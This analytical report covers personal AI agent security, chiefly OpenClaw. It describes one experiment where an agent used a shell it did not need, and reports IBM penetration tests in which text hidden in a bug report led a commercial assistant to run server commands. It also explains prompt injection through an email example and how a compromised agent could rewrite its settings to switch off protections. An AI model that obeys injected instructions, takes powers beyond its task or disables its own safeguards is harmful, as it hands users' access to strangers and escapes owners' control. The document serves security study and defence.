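Goel ran a small experiment on whether agents use more power than they need. He gave an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 five tools, including a file reader, a file writer and a shell, and ran each scenario ten times without protections. In one scenario, the task required only the file tools, but the agent used the shell in four runs. In another, commands from an untrusted source led it to access secrets in its environment variables in all ten. With so few runs, the true rate of unnecessary shell use could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 74%, but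 the result does show that an agent may use a powerful tool without an attacker suggesting it.

### How much access goes unused

The most widely quoted figure on excess rights comes from Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026), produced with the data security company Cyera. The report examined 3.6 billion permissions held by 2.4 million workers in business applications and found that 96% went unused over 90 days.

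Both publishers have a commercial interest in the result. Oso sells software for managing permissions and calls itself "the agent permissions posture company" in the press release, *The 96% Blind Spot* (2026). Its chief executive, Graham Neray, wrote in *We Finally Measured How Broken Permissions Are* that he had expected to find far too much access and had promised his team to shave his head if he was wrong. This is a reason to look at what went into the count, though it doesn't make the count false.

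Much of the 96% comes from accounts that nobody used. Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) reports that in most applications only four workers in 100 were active during the period, while the rest never opened the program. Active workers used 17% of their permissions. Together, these figures imply that less than 1% of permissions were used, rather than 4%, but a few heavily used applications could account for the difference by raising the overall average.

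The 17% figure is more relevant for someone who connects an agent to an application she works in every day. It means that she went three months without using about five in six of the permissions the agent inherits. The idle accounts matter too if the agent can open them through saved logins.

Oso counts a permission as used if the worker exercises it once, so someone allowed to read 1,000 documents who reads only one counts as having fully used that permission. The study therefore measured data access separately, and found that workers opened 9% of the sensitive records available to them. It also found that 31% of workers could change or delete sensitive data.

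An unused permission may still be necessary. An accountant may need one only when she closes the books in January, and a 90-day window could miss it. On the other hand, the sample may understate the excess, because the companies in it already pay for tools to manage access, and others may be less careful. The study covers people in company applications, not agents or home computers. Oso gives the example of an agent that reads 100% of the available records in seconds, but labels it an illustration rather than a finding. An agent that has to move a meeting has no reason to read every customer record, and unneeded permissions extend its reach when something goes wrong.

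### More tools that act

Agents have also gained more ways to use their permissions. Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, collected 177,436 agent tools that developers published on 19,388 public MCP servers between November 2024 and February 2026. Using a language model, he sorted them into tools that read data, tools that analyse it and "action" tools that change something, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Over those 16 months, action tools' share of tool use rose from 27% to 65%.

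Stein measured use by downloads, which he could match to 3,854 of the servers. A download doesn't show that an agent ever called the server's tools. The count also leaves out many of the ready-made connections that ordinary users add to ChatGPT or Claude. Software tools account for 90% of the downloads, so the trend mainly describes developers. Stein cautions that some of it may reflect pilot projects instead of routine work. Only 36% of all published tools, regardless of popularity, are action tools.

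Stein attributes the shift largely to general-purpose tools, such as those that control a browser or a whole computer. They make up 14% of published tools but 45% of downloads. These tools make least privilege harder to apply because, unlike a tool that can only create calendar events, a browser tool gives an agent access to every site where the user is logged in.

### Borrowed rights in practice

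Eykholt and colleagues at IBM Research published their paper in May 2026, but they ran its two penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into a system) in 2025. Both tests were on commercial agent products, which the team thought might be safer than open-source agents because companies review their code more strictly.

The assistant with the approved commands was one of these products. It read bug reports on GitHub and proposed fixes. The testers found that someone who could only file a bug report could include instructions that led the assistant to run commands on the company's servers. From there, the attacker could reach stored copies of other projects' code. The attacker had no permission to do any of this but used the assistant's permissions, much as Tymshare's user had used the compiler's.

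The developers had assumed that a user who asked the assistant to look at a report consented to "any and all actions performed by the agent", but the hostile text could be invisible on the page the user saw. The attribution problem also arose on the company's own servers, where existing monitoring did not raise an alarm because the commands came from a trusted internal service instead of an outside address.

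The other product let customers build their own agents. The testers could run arbitrary code on the host system, where they found internal certificates and data left over from earlier sessions. Eykholt and colleagues conclude that commercial agents had weaknesses similar to those of open-source ones, and that both products gave agents excessive privileges.

The paper's warning about agents that alter their own configuration comes from a separate review of OpenClaw's code as it stood in February 2026. OpenClaw typically runs with its user's permissions and can change its own program files and settings. Its main session runs outside a sandbox by default. In theory, a hostile instruction could therefore lead the agent to rewrite its settings and switch off its protections. On a computer that lets the user run administrator commands without a password, a compromised agent could also change passwords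 and keep control of the machine.

Eykholt and colleagues present this as a possibility and do not report carrying it out. They argue that a software update could not simply remove the possibility, because it follows from the agent's power to act as the user. If they are right, a rule such as "ask before deleting files" is only as strong as the protection on the file where OpenClaw stores it. The rule is safer if it is stored where the agent's account cannot change it.

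### The case for broad access

People install a personal agent partly to handle tasks they did not foresee. If a user had to approve access to each new folder and contact, she might find it quicker to reschedule a meeting herself. Goel considers too little access a failure too, because an agent without the tools it needs cannot do its job. He rates human approval as highly secure but slow, and warns that people who see too many approval requests stop reading them.

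Restrictions can also stop legitimate programs from working. Hardy recalls that this happened whenever Tymshare tightened its rule for opening files, which eventually contained 14 "and"s and "or"s. OpenClaw has a similar problem. Its users can restrict tools for the whole system, one agent, one session or one tool, and Eykholt and colleagues find the rules for which setting prevails complex. They warn that users may make mistakes or weaken the protections, and that an automatic check may miss a rule that is valid but isn't what the user intended.

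These are good arguments against a short, fixed list of rights, but they are weaker as a defence of giving an agent every right all the time. Over a year, a user's requests may well require everything in the right-hand column of the table, but no single request is likely to. An agent could be eligible for a wide range of rights and receive only a few for each task, for instance through credentials that cover one job and then expire.

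Hardy's experience gives some reason to think this need not be slow or cumbersome. He reports that systems built on capabilities were usually smaller than comparable conventional ones and performed very well. But their designers built them that way from the start, and he says systems that added capabilities to older mechanisms sometimes combined the disadvantages of both. Personal agents have to run on the Windows, Mac and Linux computers people already own, so they are closer to the mixed case.

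Some agents would still need broad access even if the tools for limiting it were perfect. For example, an agent that sorts a mailbox has to read the mail in it.

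## What default settings leave open

An agent that sorts mail has to read the mailbox, but it does not have to run commands without asking or accept connections from other computers. Its settings determine whether it does. OpenClaw's default settings limit fairly strictly who can contact the agent, but only loosely limit what the agent can do afterwards.

The table shows the defaults that matter most for security and how they changed during 2026. Most of the dates are for OpenClaw's documentation rather than the software, which may have changed somewhat earlier.

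| Setting | Earlier in 2026 | Latest documented default |
|---|---|---|
| Network binding (which connections the gateway accepts) | Local machine only, on a personal computer (January) | Local machine only on ordinary computers, but every network interface inside a container (October) |
| Login to the gateway | Token or password, which a flaw let outsiders bypass behind some proxies (early 2026) | Token or password, with a token generated at setup (October) |
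| Sandbox for the main session | Off (February) | Off (July) |
| Storage of credentials | Plain-text files (early 2026) | Plain-text files, with an optional alternative (May) |
| Approval of commands | No approval needed, and unanswered requests allowed (April and May) | No approval needed, but unanswered requests refused if the owner turns prompts on (November) |
| Logs and transcripts | Saved on disk, with masking of secrets that owners could adjust (May) | Saved on disk, with masking always on (September) |

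### Login, sandboxing and stored data

According to OpenClaw's *Network exposure*, the gateway refuses connections when it has no working login method, and the setup program generates a token even if only the owner's computer can connect. Any program that presents this token in a web request gets the owner's full rights over the agent, even if it asks for fewer.

A separate check covers chat. On most channels, OpenClaw sends strangers a pairing code and does not process their messages, according to OpenClaw's *Security*. Neither check applies to email.

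OpenClaw can run tools in a sandbox, but OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* lists this as off by default, so the main session's commands run directly on the owner's computer. When an owner turns sandboxing on, OpenClaw normally uses Docker, which runs software in isolated containers. The container has no network connection and cannot see the agent's usual working folder. This would contain a lot of damage, but the agent also couldn't save the plumber's invoice in the tax folder unless the owner gave it access to that folder.

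Sandboxing also takes effort to set up. People who install OpenClaw through npm, a common package manager, have to build the sandbox image themselves, and sandboxed tasks fail until they do. Even then, the gateway and any tools the owner has exempted stay outside the sandbox.

*Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) cites another research team's test of OpenClaw's default protections, which stopped an average of 17% of attacks across 47 scenarios. This figure covers all the protections together, so it does not show how much any one setting contributed.

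OpenClaw's handling of credentials drew criticism early in 2026. Tenable, which sells security scanners, reported in *From Clawdbot to Moltbot to OpenClaw* that the agent kept API keys, user profiles and memories in plain text. A Cloud Security Alliance threat analysis rated the unencrypted storage of tokens and keys as critical and recommended using the operating system's keychain, a protected store for passwords.

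Encryption would mainly help if someone stole the disk or copied a backup. An agent that works unattended must unlock its own keys, so malicious software running under the same account might be able to unlock them too. OpenClaw's *Secrets management* describes an optional alternative, available by May, in which the configuration file contains only a reference to a key stored elsewhere. OpenClaw loads the key into memory when it starts.

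When the Mac app opened the control page, it used to put the gateway's token and password in the web address, and the page then saved the token in the browser's storage. GitLab's database of software flaws links the fix to version 2026.3.7.

Transcripts of the agent's sessions can also hold secrets. OpenClaw's documentation warns that they may include pasted passwords, file contents and command output, and that any program with access to the transcript files can read them. The transcripts are useful for investigating an incident, but an agent running without a sandbox may be able to change or delete them, because they belong to the account it runs under.

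### Why accounts of the network default conflict

Censys, a company that scans the internet, states in *OpenClaw in the Wild* that OpenClaw listens only on the local machine by default. However, *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) quotes a Reddit user who wrote that the default configuration "binds the gateway to 0.0.0.0". A program bound to 0.0.0.0 accepts connections through every network interface the computer has.

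Both statements can be true because the default depends on where the gateway runs. On an ordinary computer, it listens only on 127.0.0.1. If OpenClaw detects that it is running in a container and the owner has not chosen an address, it listens on 0.0.0.0. A container has its own internal network, so a program inside it that listened only on 127.0.0.1 could not receive traffic forwarded from the host computer. OpenClaw's maintainers call this exception deliberate and tell owners to require a login when they use it.

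A gateway in a container usually can't be reached from the internet unless the owner also publishes its port, which tells Docker to forward outside traffic to the container. Docker handles published ports separately from some of the host's firewall rules, so a port the owner has blocked in a common Linux firewall may still be open.

Other companies' packages can change the network setting too. NemoClaw is NVIDIA's package for running OpenClaw. According to NVIDIA's *Understand Gateway and Secret Controls*, a preview of its documentation, NemoClaw by default forwards the control page on all network interfaces on computers that run Linux inside Windows. NVIDIA counts this as remote exposure.

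The Reddit user may have had one of these setups, but the quoted post gives no details of how they installed OpenClaw. OpenClaw's explanation of the container default dates from October and does not include the version that introduced that default, so an early release could have behaved differently, although Censys described the local default as early as January.

In a correctly configured current version, a gateway that listens beyond the local machine will not start without a login. Finding the computer's address is therefore not enough to get full access to the agent, contrary to what the same user wrote. Even in late January, Censys found that most of the exposed instances it could see required a token.

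### How a local gateway becomes reachable

While the gateway accepts only local connections, the owner cannot open the control page from another device. OpenClaw's developers recommend an encrypted tunnel, which allows remote access without making the gateway accept outside connections. Changing the gateway's network setting is quicker, but other people's computers may then be able to reach it too.

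The problem is common on rented servers, because their owners always connect from somewhere else. In its scan *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026), the security company Hunt.io looked up 2,500 addresses of exposed instances and found that 98.6% belonged to commercial hosting and cloud networks. One user in Ma and colleagues' study had chosen a rented server to keep OpenClaw away from personal files, which limits what the agent can access but makes remote access necessary for the user.

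Many server owners also use a reverse proxy, a program that receives requests from the internet and passes them to another program. Hunt.io found 49% of the exposed instances on the two standard web ports, which it took as a sign that proxies were common.

Early versions of OpenClaw trusted connections from the same machine. When a proxy ran on that machine, outside requests appeared to come from 127.0.0.1, so a stranger could get past the login. Tenable described the flaw early in 2026 and advised owners to check that their proxy passed on the sender's details correctly.

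By May, the gateway checked requests for the information that proxies add to identify the original sender. If the owner had not listed the proxy as trusted, the gateway no longer treated the connection as local. According to the October documentation, it also rejects requests that need a login if they come through an unlisted proxy on the same machine. Owners still have to configure the proxy to overwrite any sender details that visitors supply, because visitors can fake them.

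Users can also weaken the defaults by copying installation instructions. E2B's *Quick start*, from a company that provides isolated cloud computers for agents, includes a script that opens the gateway to the network and turns off a check that the browser belongs to an approved device. The script still requires a token to log in, but if the user does not choose one, it uses a sample token that anyone can read in the guide. Because the agent runs on E2B's computers, an intruder could reach the accounts connected to the agent but would not automatically get the files on the owner's laptop.

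OpenClaw has since made such scripts less dangerous. By October, the setting that turned off the device check no longer had any effect, and the gateway would not start with published sample tokens. OpenClaw's documentation does not list those tokens, so it is unclear whether they include E2B's.

### CVE-2026-25253

Keeping the gateway local did not protect users from CVE-2026-25253, the most prominent of OpenClaw's early flaws. CVE numbers identify entries in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

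OpenClaw's control page could take the gateway's address from the link that opened it. In an advisory quoted in The Hacker News (2026), Steinberger explained that the page connected to this address automatically, without checking it, and sent the saved login token. Clicking a malicious link could therefore send a user's token to an attacker's server.

With the token, the attacker could log in as the owner, change the tool settings, and run commands on the computer. Sandboxing would not have been a reliable defence, since the attacker could change its settings too. According to GitLab's entry, local-only installations were also vulnerable, because the connection to the attacker started in the user's own browser.

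The flaw received a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. Version 2026.1.29, released on January 30, fixed it. *CVE-2026-25253*, an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), lists every earlier version as vulnerable. People who run OpenClaw have to install updates or arrange for them, so some gateways stayed vulnerable after the fix was released.

Two accounts of the CVE's cause differ from Steinberger's advisory. Hunt.io attributes the CVE to a web address that gave out stored keys without a login, while Zheng and colleagues connect it to trust in local connections. The difference matters to owners because a firewall can block strangers from connecting but does not stop a browser from sending out a token.

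### Users set an agent's reach before it starts work

A study by Ma and colleagues, published in September 2026, suggests why defaults matter so much. The researchers collected about 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments mentioning OpenClaw from January 31 to April 26. They used a language model to select first-person accounts and record what mattered to each writer, which part of the agent it concerned and whether the writer was satisfied. This left 73,093 posts.

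Only about one in ten were about what the agent could access and who controlled that access. More than 70% were about whether the agent worked, what it could do on its own and what it cost. Someone whose main worry is a broken setup or a large bill may never look at the sandbox setting.

Among the posts about access, 2,425 described a result of using the agent, and 719 of these were about risk. The writers mostly described access they had granted rather than damage they had suffered. Ma and colleagues conclude that users set the limits of the agent's access when they installed it, not during a task.

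This finding rests on much less evidence than the size of the study suggests. One researcher identified the themes by reading a sample of 240 excerpts, and only 40 of them came from the group about access. Reddit users who write about OpenClaw may also differ from people who paid someone to install it and never posted about it.

An agent's access can also change between tasks. Other users in the study kept expanding it beyond the defaults after installation, including one who was preparing to give the agent a phone number and a debit card. Ma and colleagues do not report how many users later removed access.

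### Approval prompts

An approval prompt lets the owner allow or refuse an action before the agent carries it out. In principle, an owner can therefore give an agent broad permissions and still stop a harmful command. OpenClaw's rules for command approval changed several times in 2026.

On January 18, OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* (2026) stated that, by default, the program would refuse a command that needed approval if it could not show the request to anyone. By April, OpenClaw's documentation described running commands without prompts as "now the default host behavior", which suggests that an earlier default was stricter. OpenClaw also allowed commands when a request went unanswered.

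Later releases added more limited options. The documentation for version 2026.6.9 describes an "auto" mode, in which OpenClaw runs commands from an approved list and sends others to an automatic reviewer before asking a person. Since version 2026.8.1, an "always allow" approval has applied only to the same command in the same folder, and similar approvals from older versions no longer work.

According to its *Exec approvals* as of November, OpenClaw again refused unanswered requests by default. Commands still ran without prompts unless the owner changed the setting, so this affected only owners who had turned prompts on. Command approval also does not limit everything an agent does. By default, an agent with the messaging tool can send messages across conversations and chat services.

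The main argument against more prompts is approval fatigue, Goel's concern that people who see too many requests stop reading them. Ma and colleagues' study offers some evidence that prompts annoy people. One user complained that a Mac kept showing permission prompts for things the user had just told the agent to do. Another ran OpenClaw on a computer without a screen, where the approval dialogs never appeared, and had to keep a browser window open to authorise each step.

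People who posted about supervising the agent were among the least satisfied in the study. The writer got what mattered to them in only 29.4% of those posts, compared with 67.7% of posts about whether the agent completed its task. However, one user required a person to approve every message before it was sent, and this single fixed checkpoint seemed to work.

These posts show that badly placed prompts are a burden, but they don't show how often people approve requests or turn prompts off. An approval rate would also be hard to interpret by itself. Users might approve nearly every request because they don't read them or because nearly all of them are harmless. To tell which, researchers would have to include some harmful requests and count how many users refused them.

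### Defaults in other agents

Claude Code asks for permission to run commands during everyday work, and Anthropic's documentation recommends a sandbox to users who want fewer prompts. For users who want it to work unattended without prompts, Anthropic recommends a container, a virtual machine or another isolated environment. Users of both Claude Code and OpenClaw have to set up a sandbox themselves, but Anthropic presents it as a replacement for prompts, while OpenClaw's main session has neither prompts nor a sandbox by default.

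OpenClaw can use Claude Code to carry out tasks. In May, when OpenClaw ran without approval prompts, it turned off Claude Code's prompts too. By November it started Claude Code in its normal mode, but OpenClaw's approval policy still determined the answers to Claude Code's prompts. An owner who kept OpenClaw's default might therefore see no more prompts than before.

GoClaw, a similar agent, offers the same three sandbox modes as OpenClaw and also leaves sandboxing off by default. If an owner turns it on but Docker is not available, GoClaw runs the command on the host computer and logs a warning. OpenSkynet, which is based on OpenClaw, has a Docker setup script that turns sandboxing off if it cannot finish configuring the sandbox. In both cases, an owner who asked for a sandbox could be working without one and not realize it.

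Requiring approval only for sensitive steps, as ChatGPT Agent does, interrupts the user less often than requiring it for every command. But the developer must then decide in advance which steps are sensitive, which is harder for an agent that can run almost any command.

### The maintainers' reply

In OpenClaw's documentation, the maintainers defend running commands without prompts as "intentional UX [user experience], not a vulnerability by itself". They assume that each gateway has one trusted owner. In their view, prompts help that owner prevent accidents but are not a barrier against an attacker, and anyone who needs a strong barrier should use a sandbox or a separate machine.

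The maintainers apply the same reasoning to vulnerability reports. They usually close a report of prompt injection unless the attack also gets around a login, a sandbox, an approval rule or another documented protection. They acknowledge that no setup is perfectly secure and advise owners to begin with "the smallest access that still works".

By October, the maintainers were calling OpenClaw's defaults "conservative" and telling users who kept them that they were "in good shape." That is reasonable for the network and chat settings on an ordinary computer. It is harder to defend for commands, because the default gives the agent broad access from the start, the opposite of what the maintainers advise.

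The argument about trust has a similar weakness. Even if only the owner is allowed to give the agent orders, the agent also reads email from strangers, and by default no one has to approve the commands it then runs.

OpenClaw includes an audit command that warns about some of these combinations, but it helps only if owners know to run it and act on the result. ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw's Security Boundaries* (2026), an automated summary of one user's experiment, describes a test of version 2026.9.3 on a Mac mini. The audit reported a critical problem because sandboxing was off while a small model had web access. The agent read, changed and deleted files outside its working folder. The test covered only one person's setup, but the result is consistent with the documented defaults.

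## Agents reachable from the public internet

A gateway that accepts outside connections is easy to find because a scanner can try every address in IPv4, the internet's older and most common numbering system, within hours. Security companies have used such scans to count OpenClaw instances since January 2026, and their totals range from 635 to more than 600,000. Some of that range is due to growth, but much of it comes from differences in what each count includes. Even an accurate total would not show how many of these agents a stranger could take over.

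### How a scan recognises an agent

A scanner first checks whether an address accepts connections on a particular port, a number that directs network traffic to one program on a computer. OpenClaw uses port 18789 by default, but other programs can use it too, so the scanner then checks the response for features specific to OpenClaw. In late January, Censys searched for pages titled "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control". Cruz's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* describes a probe run by the security ratings company Bitsight that checked port 18789 across the internet every day and could detect the program under all three of its names.

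By the end of March, Censys could identify OpenClaw from web headers, encryption certificates and other patterns in its responses (CyberDesserts, 2026, *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not*). A narrower method counts only services that identify themselves by name. CyberDesserts warns that the two methods can give totals that differ by a factor of 1,000 on the same day.

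Home routers hide many agents from these scans, because they usually reject connections that no device in the home has requested. Tunnels also hide agents, because the gateway opens an outgoing connection to a company such as Cloudflare, and visitors reach it through that company's address. Censys reported that many owners used Cloudflare's tunnels, but it knew of no authoritative count. A scan of port 18789 also misses gateways that owners have put behind a proxy on another port. If the tunnel or proxy has no login, anyone who learns its web address can use the agent, so an agent that a scan misses may still be unsafe.

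Modat's *Moltbot Unmasked* instead looked for the messages that devices such as printers send to announce themselves on a local network. In late January, Modat's scanner received OpenClaw announcements from 1,487 hosts, including computer names, file paths and port numbers. Modat could reach a control page on only 88 of these hosts. People on the same office or café Wi-Fi as an agent could receive these details even if internet scans cannot detect the agent.

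### The published counts

SecurityScorecard, another ratings company, published several totals in quick succession. Its *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* describes a dashboard that the company updated every 15 minutes, so the figure in a news story depended on when the reporter looked. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gives an early total, and Constantinescu's *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (2026) gives a much higher one. The latest count is in ClawBeat's *Companies are building with AI* (2026), an automated summary of an Axios article about Censys data.

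| Date in 2026 | Scanning company | Reported by | Method and unit | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 26–28 | Modat | Modat | Web search for reachable control pages | 635 |
| Last week of January | Censys | Censys | Instances with one of the two older names in the page title | About 1,000, rising to 21,639 by January 31 |
| January 27 to February 8 | Bitsight | Cruz | Daily probe of port 18789; distinct instances seen at least once | More than 30,000 |
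| About February 9 | SecurityScorecard | Infosecurity Magazine | Internet-wide scan; instances and addresses | 40,214 instances on 28,663 addresses |
| February 12 | SecurityScorecard | Constantinescu | Later total from the same company; instances | More than 135,000 |
| March 31 | Censys | CyberDesserts | Response patterns on four ports; live instances | 63,070 |
| October 13 | Censys | ClawBeat | Exposed control pages | More than 54,000 |

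Bitsight's figure of 30,000 is cumulative, so it includes servers that appeared in only one daily scan. The Censys figure for March includes only instances that had responded to a very recent scan.

SecurityScorecard's early total includes an average of 1.4 instances per address. One computer can run several gateways, and a scan may count the same gateway twice if it responds on two ports. Other companies count machines instead. Cyera's *The OpenClaw Security Saga* reports 24,478 distinct servers found with Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices.

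Counts also depend on which names the search includes. Censys's January query did not include "OpenClaw". Bitsight first saw that name online on January 30, a day before the Censys count, so the omission probably had little effect on the result. The same query in March could have missed most newer installations.

Some apparent agents are decoys (honeypots) that researchers set up to attract and observe attackers. Modat identified one of the control pages it found as a decoy, on a machine with 25 open ports. A better disguised decoy could be mistaken for a real agent.

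These differences make it hard to tell whether exposure has risen or fallen. Constantinescu describes SecurityScorecard's total of 135,000 as a sharp jump from counts reported earlier the same day. Tens of thousands of owners are unlikely to have exposed their agents within hours, so the company was probably finding gateways that were already online or counting them differently.

This total and the 63,070 instances in March come from different companies, but CyberDesserts compares them and concludes that exposure fell by about 53% in six weeks, partly because owners responded to warnings. Censys's figures rose between January and March, although its method also changed. They then fell by about 14% by October, if the control pages in ClawBeat's summary are comparable with the instances in March. Over nine months, exposed systems running any of 44 AI products rose from about 164,000 to nearly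 268,000, so OpenClaw did not follow the general trend.

About half of the instances in March were on servers from the Chinese cloud companies Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. Bitsight had also matched some addresses to healthcare, finance and government organisations. Cruz considers these more worrying because the agents may be running inside company networks.

### The claims of 250,000 and 500,000

The figure of 250,000 exposed OpenClaw instances comes from a public website, the OpenClaw Exposure Watchboard. *250k+ OpenClaw Instances Exposed Online* (AI Insight Log) gives the total as 250,586. A March blog post, *250,000 AI Agent Instances Exposed on the Internet* (2026), repeats the 250,000 figure. *OpenClaw Security Exposure Watchboard* (fanweixiao) gives a later total of 605,904.

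Entries on the watchboard are labeled active, but each record also has an activity status, which suggests that some are inactive. If the site keeps old entries, its total can grow even when the number of agents online does not. The site also promotes a company that sells secure hosting for agents, so it benefits from a large total.

The figure of 500,000 comes from Etay Maor, an executive at the security company Cato Networks. According to Claw Times, he looked it up on Censys during a VentureBeat interview at the RSAC 2026 security conference and read out "almost half a million", compared with 230,000 a week earlier. CyberDesserts used Censys data from the end of March, the same month as the conference, and found 63,070, about an eighth as many. The two searches must have counted different things, but Maor's quoted remarks do not include his search terms. Until someone can repeat his search,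 the CyberDesserts figure is better evidence of how many instances were live, because CyberDesserts published its query.

Cruz found that a popular map said to show OpenClaw instances around the world actually showed terrorist incidents between 1970 and 2015.

### Reachable, open, outdated or compromised

"Exposed" can describe a gateway with a strong login or one that a criminal already controls. The danger depends on whether a stranger can reach the gateway, whether it requires a login, whether it has a known flaw and whether anyone has broken in.

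The counts in the table show only how many gateways a scanner can reach. Most of the instances Censys saw in January still required a token.

Few sources estimate how many gateways have no login. TeckPath's *What Is OpenClaw and Why Is It Spreading Fast* reports that a researcher found roughly 1,000 such gateways in the weeks after the program became popular. That would be about 5% of the Censys total for January 31, but the two counts may cover different dates and kinds of installation.

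A login doesn't always provide effective protection. Cruz set the token on a test installation to the single letter "a", and OpenClaw accepted it. Versions before the rename to OpenClaw could also run without a login. The first release under the new name removed this option, but Bitsight saw the number of instances of the older Moltbot version continue to grow afterwards, so some people were apparently still installing it.

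A gateway may also run a version with a known flaw. On February 3, four days after the fix for CVE-2026-25253 came out, Hunt.io counted more than 17,500 exposed instances that it considered vulnerable (*Hunting OpenClaw Exposures*). To exploit the flaw, an attacker still needed the owner to open a malicious link.

SecurityScorecard classified 63% of the deployments it observed as vulnerable. It also considered 12,812 instances open to remote code execution, meaning an attacker could run commands on the computer from elsewhere. That is 32% of the 40,214 instances, or 45% of the 28,663 addresses if each of the 12,812 had its own address. The 63% must therefore refer to another group or a broader definition of "vulnerable", so it is not the share open to remote takeover.

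SecurityScorecard linked 549 exposed OpenClaw instances to earlier breach activity. SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026) describes this as a sign that attackers had already compromised some of the systems around these agents. The link does not show that attackers got in through OpenClaw, because the breach might have happened before OpenClaw was installed, or have involved another program or a previous user of a rented IP address.

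### Attacks and leaked credentials

Attackers look for exposed gateways. Cruz quotes the operators of a decoy on port 18789, who recorded the first probes within minutes. Some visitors tried to manipulate the language model with text. The more sophisticated ones ignored the model and contacted the gateway directly, trying to get past the login, force the gateway to use an older, unpatched version of its protocol, and run commands. The operators concluded that these visitors had read OpenClaw's source code, because every function they tried exists in it. This is a second-hand account of one decoy, and it does not show how often such attempts succeed against real agents.

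CyberDesserts also cites data from GreyNoise, a company that monitors scanning traffic. On March 31, 9,993 addresses were probing port 18789, and GreyNoise classified 3,282 of them as malicious. CyberDesserts cautions that these scanners may have been looking for something other than OpenClaw, which is not the only software that uses the port.

MITRE (2026), a non-profit that catalogues attack methods, included exposed control pages in its OpenClaw investigations. Changing an agent's configuration was among the most common techniques in these investigations.

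Someone who gains control of an agent may be able to use it to find its owner's keys without knowing where they are stored. Cruz asked a test agent for its configuration file, which did not contain the Anthropic API key. After a second request, the agent searched the computer with ordinary commands until it found the key. An intruder may also find data beyond the agent's own. CyberDesserts reports that thousands of the hosts with exposed agents also had database services, though it is not known whether these held real data.

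Some secrets were available without an attack. Modat found public web folders containing identity keys and pairing codes for Signal, Telegram and WhatsApp, which could let someone impersonate an agent. According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Exposes Widespread Security Vulnerabilities and Data Leaks* (2026), more than 1,800 exposed instances leaked keys and other sensitive data. It is unclear how many of these secrets were copied or used.

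Claw Times also reports that on February 22, a user called "fluffyduck" advertised access to a chief executive's agent on BreachForums, a forum where criminals trade stolen data. The advertisement alone does not prove that the seller had access or got it through an exposed gateway. Overall, there is good evidence that attackers search for exposed agents and that some agents leak credentials, but much less evidence of how many agents attackers have taken over.

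### How long exposure lasts

The best long-term evidence is on Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computer. It has no built-in login. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned its default port every day from February 2025 to February 2026 and obtained data for 362 days. They found 152,137 addresses over the year, about 9.5 times the 16,059 they found on the last day.

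The watchboard's total of 605,904 is about 9.6 times the number of live OpenClaw instances in March. The similarity may be a coincidence, but a list that keeps old entries could reach that total without hundreds of thousands of agents being online at once.

Half of the Ollama addresses appeared on five days or fewer, and 26.4% appeared on only one. On an average day, about 775 new addresses appeared and 761 disappeared, so the total stayed fairly steady despite a lot of turnover.

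These figures understate how long installations were exposed because they track addresses, so a server that moves to a new address counts as one disappearance and one arrival. Some addresses also stayed visible for months. Xu and colleagues saw 6,619 of them, or 4.4% of the total, on at least 180 days each. These addresses account for at least 1.2 million of the study's roughly 4.8 million daily sightings, so they made up at least a quarter of what an attacker would have found on an average day.

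Few owners installed updates. For each of five known flaws, Xu and colleagues identified the addresses running a version without the fix and checked them again at the end of the study. Depending on the flaw, 0.43% to 2.90% of these addresses had updated, while 30% to 65% had disappeared. Another 882 to 1,796 addresses per flaw first appeared after the first check, running a version that lacked the fix.

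The share of installations running outdated versions can fall even when existing owners do not update. In the two months after a fix for a flaw that let attackers bypass authentication, the share running an older version fell from 61% to 41%, mainly because new installations used newer software. An older version number also does not prove that an attacker could exploit the flaw with a particular owner's settings.

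OpenClaw owners may behave differently, since someone who messages an agent every day has more reason to maintain it than someone who has forgotten a test server. But they have to handle updates themselves, and SiliconANGLE reported in February that only a minority of exposed instances ran the latest release. Some of the rest may have been only one version behind, but the continued growth in Moltbot instances suggests that others were much further behind. A study that followed individual OpenClaw instances, as Xu and colleagues did for Ollama, could show whether owners install security fixes or just take their instances offline.

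## How hostile text takes control of an agent's permissions

An agent still reads text written by strangers even if its owner installs every update and keeps the gateway off the internet. If the model follows instructions in a stranger's email, the sender can use the agent's permissions without a password or a software flaw.

### Why models confuse information with orders

A language model reads its standing instructions, the user's request and any email as one sequence of text. Labels can mark where each part begins, and developers train models to give the user's words more weight than an email's. But the labels are part of the same sequence, and Wang and colleagues describe attacks that imitate them to make an outsider's words appear to come from the user.

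Models are useful because they follow instructions in ordinary language, but this also makes them vulnerable. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, points out that they follow such instructions whether these come from the user or from a web page. Willison, a software developer, coined the term prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form becomes part of a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the typed text to the database separately, but there is no dependable equivalent for language models.

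Willison distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which a person tricks a model into breaking its developer's rules. A jailbreaker usually wants the forbidden answer, while the user of a hijacked agent is the victim. He warns that developers who confuse the two may dismiss prompt injection as just embarrassing chatbot replies. A model's response to the same text also varies, so an agent that ignores a hostile email once may follow its instructions the next time.

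### From an email to an action

Suppose an agent checks its user's inbox every half hour and summarises new messages. A gardening newsletter arrives with an extra line at the bottom, an instruction for any assistant that reads it to reply with the word "tulip".

The line can reach the model only if the agent has access to the email containing it. If the user has limited the agent to messages from people she knows, the agent won't read the newsletter.

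If the line gets through, the model may summarise it or obey it. If the model obeys, it returns a tool call to send a reply, and OpenClaw does not check whether the user wanted to send one.

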